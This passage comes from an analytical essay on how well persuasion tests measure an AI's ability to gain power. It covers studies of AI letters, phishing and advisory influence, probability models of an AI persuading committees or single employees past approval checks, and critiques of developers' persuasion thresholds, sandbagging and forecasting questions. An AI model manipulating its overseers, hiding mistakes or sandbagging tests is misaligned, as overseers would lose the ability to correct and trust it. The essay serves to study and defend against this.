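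The reply rate was only 2 percentage points lower for the AI's emails than for those written by people. On gun control and health the rates were almost identical, and on education the AI did slightly better, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes it did about 4 points worse. A current model would be unlikely to make some of the AI's mistakes. For example, one email introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious.

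A reply doesn't show that a legislator changed their mind. Offices often answer people they disagree with, and a staff member may write the reply. The experiment tested whether AI could pass for a constituent, which could matter even if no letter persuades anyone. Legislators use their mail to judge what voters want, so thousands of fake letters could mislead them about public opinion. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings.

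Later research hasn't filled this gap. The Social Science Research Council describes a planned follow-up project that would survey American adults about how AI-written letters affect their willingness to contact politicians. The survey wouldn't show whether AI can change a legislator's vote.

### Judges with machine advice

Judges have real authority, and some have received advice from machines for years. In many American courts, a risk score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores. Most come from fairly simple statistical formulas, and none involves a back-and-forth argument with the judge, so the studies measure how advice influences judges, not how a persuasive chatbot would.

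In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the score's influence, because many of the decisions would have been the same without it. If judges who never saw the score would have agreed with it 68% of the time, for example, the score might have changed only about two decisions in a hundred.

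The trial found no significant effect on how often judges wrongly predicted whether someone would reoffend. The scores could still have changed individual decisions, because improvements and new mistakes can cancel out. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that such scores have had modest effects on decisions at most. Judges often overrule the scores, and in one study the scores' influence shrank over time.

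This is decent evidence that professionals don't automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a judge who distrusts a score can ignore it, but a chatbot can answer the judge's objections.

### Professionals who check an AI's work

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study closer to the job of overseeing an AI. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its answers, the model tended to defend them more forcefully, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers conclude that having a person check an AI's work isn't a sufficient safeguard. However, their main finding is about how the model behaved under questioning, and doesn't establish how often the consultants gave in.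 Asking the AI whether it is right is also a weak test, and the researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions directly, although its 320 participants were recruited online and were not professionals. They predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

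The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. A further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, which is the main thing an overseer has to do. The participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. Someone who approves a change to a security system may never find out, so they have less chance to notice that the AI is misleading them.

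*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial with public-sector workers, most of whom said they had edited the AI's output using their own knowledge. The AI improved their work on some tasks but not others. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another trial, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients than doctors with conventional resources. Results like these give professionals a sensible reason to keep asking AI for advice.

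Two experiments on advice, neither designed around senior decision-makers, show how badly appearances can predict influence:

- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used 30 tasks, including investment choices and support for public policies. The AI was more flattering than critical in all of them, yet its advice pulled the decisions of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 SD closer together. A chatbot can sound as if it agrees with someone while moving them the other way.
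- Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with an AI, another person or nobody. They rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations didn't differ between the three groups.

The second result may differ from that of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI did raise donations, because the AIs had different purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was trying to raise money, whereas Maier and colleagues' participants were getting advice. An AI's purpose may matter more than how convincing people find it.

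An assistant's bias can also affect political choices, judging by the title of a 2024 paper by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, cited in *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025). In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, hidden arguments had very little effect, but they appeared in conversations about other things. A minister who asks an assistant which policy to choose is asking for arguments about that decision, so tests in which people discuss the issue directly are a better guide.

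### Phishing trials as a measure of action

Phishing emails impersonate someone trustworthy to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. Researchers and employers send harmless versions to see who falls for them. Unlike most persuasion experiments, these trials measure behavior and include people who ignore the message.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with human experts in a small trial. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run as part of a university's security training.

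| Trial | Recipients | Clicked generic emails | Clicked emails personalised by AI | Clicked emails personalised by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The small trial, often cited as evidence that AI matches human experts at phishing, had only about 25 people in each group, so the AI's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 34% to 73%. The recipients had also signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. In the larger trial, personalisation by AI clearly helped, but humans who personalised their emails got more than twice as many clicks per message as the AI did. In text conversations, by contrast, AI beat champion debaters. One possible reason for the difference is that an email has to work in a few lines, so the AI gains little from being able to write hundreds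 of words in a second.

A low success rate per message can still be dangerous if messages are cheap. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising an email with AI at about 3 cents. At the measured rates, an attacker would need about 2.4 times as many AI emails as human ones to get the same number of clicks, but the extra emails would cost very little.

Getting someone to click a link also falls far short of controlling a decision. The recipient may close the page without entering a password, and the password may not give access to anything important. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. A single report can end a whole phishing campaign.

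There is slight evidence that better-tailored messages could weaken this protection. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) had working adults rate AI-written phishing emails in a survey that told them what the emails were. The odds that they would say they'd click rose by 28% with each step up in personalisation, enough to take a 10% share to about 12%. Among those who said they wouldn't click, fewer chose to report the email and more chose to delete it, which protects the recipient but doesn't warn anyone else. These were stated intentions, though, and people may act differently in a busy inbox.

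None of these trials tested people whose job was to guard an AI system. They would probably be more suspicious than the average university email user, but nobody has published a figure for how much more.

### Committees and the most susceptible person

Even with a perfect estimate of how often an AI persuades one official, we couldn't predict how often it gets its way without also knowing how many people have to agree.

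Suppose a committee of nine has to approve a plan that all its members oppose, and an AI has a 20% chance of winning over each member. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so that winning over one member makes no difference to the chance of winning over another. The AI needs at least five votes:

P(majority) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.02

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The AI succeeds about 2% of the time, a tenth of its chance with any single member.

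By contrast, an AI that needs help from only one of 100 employees, and has a 2% chance of persuading each, succeeds about 87% of the time if the outcomes are independent and nobody reports it. That is more than forty times the chance of success in the previous example, even though the AI is ten times less likely to persuade each person, because it needs only one of them.

Both results depend heavily on independence. Committee members listen to each other, and may all read the same briefing. An AI could also change what each member expects the others to do, as in Linch's example of generals deciding whether to back a coup, and so move the whole group at once. At the opposite extreme from independence, either everyone gives in or nobody does:

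| How people's decisions are related | Majority of nine, 20% each | Any one of 100, 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 87% |
| Everyone gives in or nobody does | 20% | 2% |

Shared information therefore makes the committee more vulnerable but a lone employee less likely to act differently from the rest. An organisation that gives all nine committee members the same AI adviser could lose most of the protection of having nine members.

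The committee calculation also assumes that everyone starts opposed. If four members already support the plan, the AI has to persuade only one of the other five, and its chance of success rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A close vote can therefore also depend on the most susceptible member.

An average success rate is a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade at least one person in an organisation. Suppose a test finds that an AI succeeds with 0.9% of an organisation's 100 employees on average. If they are all equally susceptible, the chance that at least one gives in is about 60%. If 99 would never give in and one would do so 90% of the time, the average is still 0.9%, but the chance is 90%. A persuasion experiment that reports only the average attitude shift can't distinguish between these two cases. Measuring how much people differ would require testing the same people several times, since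 a single success may just be luck.

Requiring a second person's approval helps, but how much depends on who can give it. If any two of the 100 employees can approve the plan together, the AI still succeeds about 60% of the time. If the employees work in 50 fixed pairs and both members of a pair have to agree, it succeeds only about 2% of the time, assuming each employee gives in independently of the others. Fixed pairs are safer because an employee who gives in can't choose another who has also given in as the second approver.

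### Handing decisions to an AI because it performs well

An AI could also gain control over decisions without persuading anyone, because people may willingly hand the job to a system that does it better.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent AI. People who hold this view argue that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

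Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He said the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

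Amodei's distinction is useful, but enough tasks together can amount to a lot of control. Claude already wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing nearly all the code of a company that builds AI involves thousands of small choices, too many for its staff to study each one closely. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps build its successors, because the systems could otherwise improve faster than people can control.

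The comparison with cars works best when results are quick and easy to count. Crashes are both, but the effects of a tax policy may take decades to appear, and people will still disagree about whether they were good. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but its strict approach closely matched that of students whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. According to the paper, whether AI should replace judges may depend on old disputes about what judging is for. When people disagree about what counts as a good decision, an AI or its maker could gain authority by persuading them to adopt a standard on which the AI does well.

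Delegation becomes manipulation if the AI hides its mistakes to keep the job, but not if the AI reports its record honestly and people understand what they are handing over. Either way, delegation is easier to reverse while someone can still notice bad decisions and do the work without the AI.

Elected politicians have a further reason to be careful about relying on AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports survey evidence that people in Britain and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to it. A company deciding how much of its code an AI should write faces much less pressure from voters.

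## Writing capability thresholds and forecasting questions about persuasion

Several AI developers have tried to base rules on persuasion tests by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. Forecasters have also asked when a model would cross one of these thresholds. Both the rules and the forecasts depend on the tests being a valid proxy and on developers continuing to run them. OpenAI dropped its persuasion measure in April 2025, so a forecasting question about that measure lost most of its meaning.

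### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each risk from Low to Critical and tied its decisions to the grades a model received with safeguards in place.

| Persuasion level | What the model can match | What OpenAI could do with it |
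|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | An op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a random person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | No human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce persuasion up to its own level of ability with almost no effort. That fits the later finding that much of AI's advantage comes from speed and volume. But the step from Medium to High is very large. Canvassers, champion debaters and famous columnists all fall between a random person and someone who can change a country, so the models that beat elite debaters in 2026 would have had no separate level. OpenAI called its levels speculative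 and didn't define a country-wide change agent.

### The r/changemyview percentile test

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model o1, describes a test based on the Reddit forum r/changemyview:

1. OpenAI collected old posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies that people had written.
2. Its models wrote their own replies to the posts.
3. Human evaluators read a post with a human or AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
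4. From 3,000 of these grades, OpenAI calculated the chance that a random AI reply would beat a random human one.

OpenAI treated this chance as a percentile. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models scored roughly in the 80th to 90th percentile, and OpenAI would have considered a score above the 95th clearly superhuman. It rated o1 Medium for persuasion overall.

The percentile compares replies rather than people, and it depends on consistency as well as quality. Suppose grades follow a bell curve and the AI's average is one standard deviation above the human average. If the AI's replies vary as much as the human ones, the AI scores 76. If they vary a fifth as much, it scores 84 with the same average. The human baseline is also vague because OpenAI chose replies that were already persuasive, so a score of 85 doesn't mean that a model beats 85% of the forum's users. Evaluators could also give a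 reply a high grade without changing their own minds.

Even a perfect percentile score would have been hard to connect to the levels, because a model could write better forum replies than nearly anyone and still be unable to change a country.

By February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* no longer included the percentile test. It said OpenAI was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world risk also depends on personalisation, distribution at scale and how people encounter the content over time. The remaining tests were games between AI models, and GPT-4.5's rating was again Medium.

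### Why OpenAI removed the category

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion altogether. To be tracked, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
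- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. Severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2023 framework had a similar standard for catastrophic harm and still included persuasion. Measurability is a more likely reason, given OpenAI's doubts about its own tests. The last criterion is also a more likely reason, because voters can later remove a government they elected under a chatbot's influence.

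OpenAI said many of the problems needed societal solutions. It said it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that persuasion might now become a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk category.

OpenAI kept some forms of manipulation in what it calls research categories, which it studies but tracks less closely. One covers AI that can carry out long plans without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another covers AI that undermines its own safeguards, for instance through deception. Both are more relevant to AI gaining power than a comparison with an op-ed, but neither includes a separate score for persuasion.

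### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite, introducing a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still labels the threshold "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that it could reasonably be expected to add to severe, large-scale harm. This definition covers behaviour and high stakes, which the percentile test left out, but doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial.

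Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a manipulation test for that model. Researchers recruited 610 British participants through Prolific. Some talked to an AI, which the researchers had told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition.

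Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but wasn't significantly more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that the results weren't close to its alert threshold, which is set below the capability threshold to give early warning. The report's text gives no number for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came or forecast when a later model will reach it.

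One test can't cover every high-stakes context either. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. An AI's success in one domain didn't predict its success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. An AI's result on petitions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would persuade a bank's risk officer.

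If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model outside the company. The framework doesn't require this step for internal use, because it treats manipulation as a form of misuse by outsiders. But many of the overseers an AI might try to manipulate probably work inside the company. A separate threshold, for stealth and a model's awareness of its situation, does cover high-risk internal use, but the definition of that threshold doesn't mention persuasion.

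### The European code and other developers

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) sets out commitments a developer could make and links to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four primary risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The harms that count include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society, so a manipulated election could qualify even if nobody died. Qualifying would be harder under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The developer still has to work out what level of manipulation is unacceptable.

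xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) relies on a single manipulation test, a game that OpenAI had used. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without saying it first or letting the other guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini. xAI concluded that, since the game is particularly simple, a model that does badly at it is unlikely to pose significant risks through advanced persuasion.

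That conclusion is hard to accept, because Grok 4.20 was one of the AI persuaders in the 2026 British study that found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. That result averaged several models, so Grok may have done worse than the others. Still, a poor score at a word game is weak evidence that a model can't persuade people.

Persuasion was never a standard part of these policies. METR's *Common Elements* compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first three companies to publish detailed ones. It gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples of the threats they covered. Persuasion is not among the examples, although OpenAI had a category for it at the time.

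### Forecasting questions that relied on OpenAI

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion" by the end of 2025. Pre-mitigation means before the company adds safeguards. An early forecast from 11 people was 52%, which later fell to 15%. In February 2025, ten people forecast 41% on the same question in a Metaculus tournament run by a Harvard student group.

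OpenAI graded GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, then stopped grading persuasion in its April revision. Read literally, the question then had almost no way to resolve yes, and a no would reflect OpenAI's change of policy rather than how persuasive its models had become. A page for the student tournament lists its version as closed and awaiting resolution on Metaculus. Dropping or changing a measure doesn't always prevent a question from resolving yes. OpenAI also split up its model autonomy category in April, but a similar question about that category resolved yes on Metaculus.

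The persuasion question was part of a wider survey about AI progress in 2025, which had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey asked whether OpenAI's risk scores would rise above those of o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scored Medium on persuasion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which introduces the next edition, lists its subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began with general AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Persuasion isn't a main subject of either the 2026 survey or the panel.

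The prediction market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023, so the later withdrawal of a measure doesn't affect it. It also counts unreleased models. However, its author decides the result, and would have to judge whether a model was as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

Forecasters can also estimate the chance that a measure will stay in use. About a year ahead, a small play-money market, *Which risk categories and concepts will be explicitly tracked*, gave an 84% chance that OpenAI would be tracking persuasion at the end of 2024. If a category had an 84% chance of surviving each year, it would have a 42% chance of lasting five years (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42). Forecasting a long-range question that depends on one company's category therefore partly means forecasting that company's policies.

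### Refusals, ethics and thresholds without consequences

A model that refuses to take a test can look less capable than it is. OpenAI left the finished version of o1 out of a comparison of short political messages because it refused to write them. A version without the safeguards won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o. Refusals protect ordinary users, but someone who stole a model or bypassed its safeguards could recover much of the ability. A threshold should therefore apply to a version that doesn't refuse. Even that version might deliberately underperform, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

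Even when a model complies with instructions to manipulate people, ethics limits what researchers can test. King says that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to evaluate manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Anyone writing a threshold therefore has to say beforehand which result from a milder test would be alarming.

Crossing a threshold may also change nothing. OpenAI's Medium grade didn't prevent a release, and the company later removed the labels Low and Medium from its framework because they had no operational role. Google DeepMind can raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company thinks the model is still far from the main threshold. It can also consider whether rivals already offer similar models with few safeguards. Either decision could be reasonable, but outsiders can't predict the consequences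 of a result if the company decides them afterwards.

### A procedure for writing better questions

These steps work for a company's threshold as well as a forecaster's question:

1. Name the path to power. Mass opinion, key individuals, recruited helpers, dependence and concentrated power each call for different evidence.

2. Pick the quantity that the path needs. For an election, that is the change in votes after rivals respond. For an approach to an overseer, it is the chance of success before somebody reports the attempt.

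3. Fix the comparison group, such as a neutral conversation or human persuaders. For humans, specify who they are, how long they prepare, what they earn and whether they can use AI themselves.

4. Fix the delay. In the test on social media that preceded *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks. A question with a threshold of 0.15 would have had a different answer on each date.

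5. Fix the setting. Say whether people can ignore the AI, whether they know about the test, and whether the result includes those it never reached.

6. Fix the outcome. In one of OpenAI's games, a model playing a con artist asks another AI for money. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 received payments most often, largely by asking for only $2 or $3, while the company's deep research model collected more in total. The two measures had different winners.

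7. Name who will run the study and who will decide the answer. Otherwise the question is partly about whether anyone bothers to do the research.

8. Say what happens if the study never takes place or the measure changes. The question should usually be void, because resolving it as no would treat missing research as evidence of safety.

A company's threshold needs one more step, a commitment to a particular action by a particular date.

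### Turning a weak question into a strong one

The Metaculus question names no path, and it borrows its outcome from a company's grade. A forecaster worried about AI getting past its overseers could replace it with this made-up question:

Will a workplace trial published by the end of 2028 show that an AI gets forbidden requests approved at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than professional human testers do?

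The question would come with these rules:

- The trial covers 200 teams whose ordinary work includes approving access or changes to computer systems. A computer randomly assigns half to an AI and half to people who test companies' security for a living.
- Each persuader has three months and the same information about the team. The requests break a written rule but can do no damage. The AI is a version that doesn't refuse the task.
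- A persuader succeeds if someone approves a request before anyone on the team reports the persuader, and if nobody reports or reverses the approval in the next 30 days.
- All 200 teams count, including those that ignore every message.
- A named university group and the employers have agreed to run the trial, and an independent panel decides the answer.
- If the trial doesn't take place, the question is void.

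Employers already send simulated phishing emails, so a trial like this raises fewer ethical concerns than a secret experiment on strangers. Participants could agree to it on terms like those of the eight-week chatbot experiment. If the human testers succeeded with 20% of their teams and the AI's true rate was 40%, a standard test would detect the difference nearly 90% of the time. But the measured gap would be under 20 points about half the time, so forecasters should consider the size of the gap as well as the yes-or-no result.

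### Working out how far a result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI already has a dangerous ability to manipulate overseers. After a result, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

new probability = 0.10 × a / (0.10 × a + 0.90 × b)

Here a is the chance of seeing the result if the ability exists, and b is the chance if it doesn't. The table compares a typical survey experiment with a field trial like the one above. All the numbers are illustrative.

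| Result | Chance if the ability exists (a) | Chance if it doesn't (b) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shifts attitudes in a survey | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| AI fails to shift them | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| AI has a durable effect in the field | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| AI has no such effect | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |

The successful survey changes the forecast very little, because an AI without the dangerous ability would probably have succeeded too. On average, the field trial removes about ten times as much uncertainty as the survey, by the value-of-information formula used in *CruxBench*. Finding no effect in the field trial is only moderately reassuring, because an AI with the ability could still fail, for example if the testers didn't bring out its full skill.

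A survey that found no persuasive effect would be slightly more reassuring than a field trial that found none. But so many surveys have found an effect that forecasters should no longer expect many to fail, so another survey is unlikely to teach them much.

Forecasters also can't keep adding 2 percentage points for every successful survey experiment, because the results aren't independent. The experiments mostly have paid volunteers, willing listeners and low stakes in common, so once one has succeeded, the next would probably succeed whether or not the dangerous ability exists. Ten successes would raise the probability from 10% to 38% only if they were independent.

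The result for the field trial depends heavily on the 5% chance that an AI without the ability would pass. If that chance were 20%, perhaps because the human testers performed poorly, a pass would raise the forecast to only 25%. The quality of the comparison group therefore affects the conclusion as much as the sample size does.

### Whether these proxies are worth tracking

The case against tracking persuasion scores is that they measure the wrong thing. Velez and colleagues conclude from their eight-week experiment that surveys probably overstate the danger to democracies, and Linch gives real-world effects more weight than experiments. Someone who shares these views might instead spend the money on watching for covert campaigns and changes in how people use chatbots.

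*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI treats persuasion as a mundane and reversible threat, and argues that it won't stay that way. Google DeepMind takes a middle position. It keeps a threshold but doesn't recommend very costly security for models that reach it, partly because it expects that harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

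Relying on monitoring makes sense for mass persuasion because the harm would be slow, giving journalists, rival campaigns and researchers time to respond. That reasoning is weak when an AI is persuading one overseer, whose decision could take minutes and leave no public trace. Dropping a general persuasion score is therefore easier to defend than having no test of whether AI can manipulate the people who control it.

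Survey experiments are still useful for comparing models and checking whether a safeguard makes a model less persuasive, and they are much cheaper than field trials. But another survey experiment showing that a new model shifts attitudes by 10 points shouldn't trigger a major safety decision or change a takeover forecast by much.
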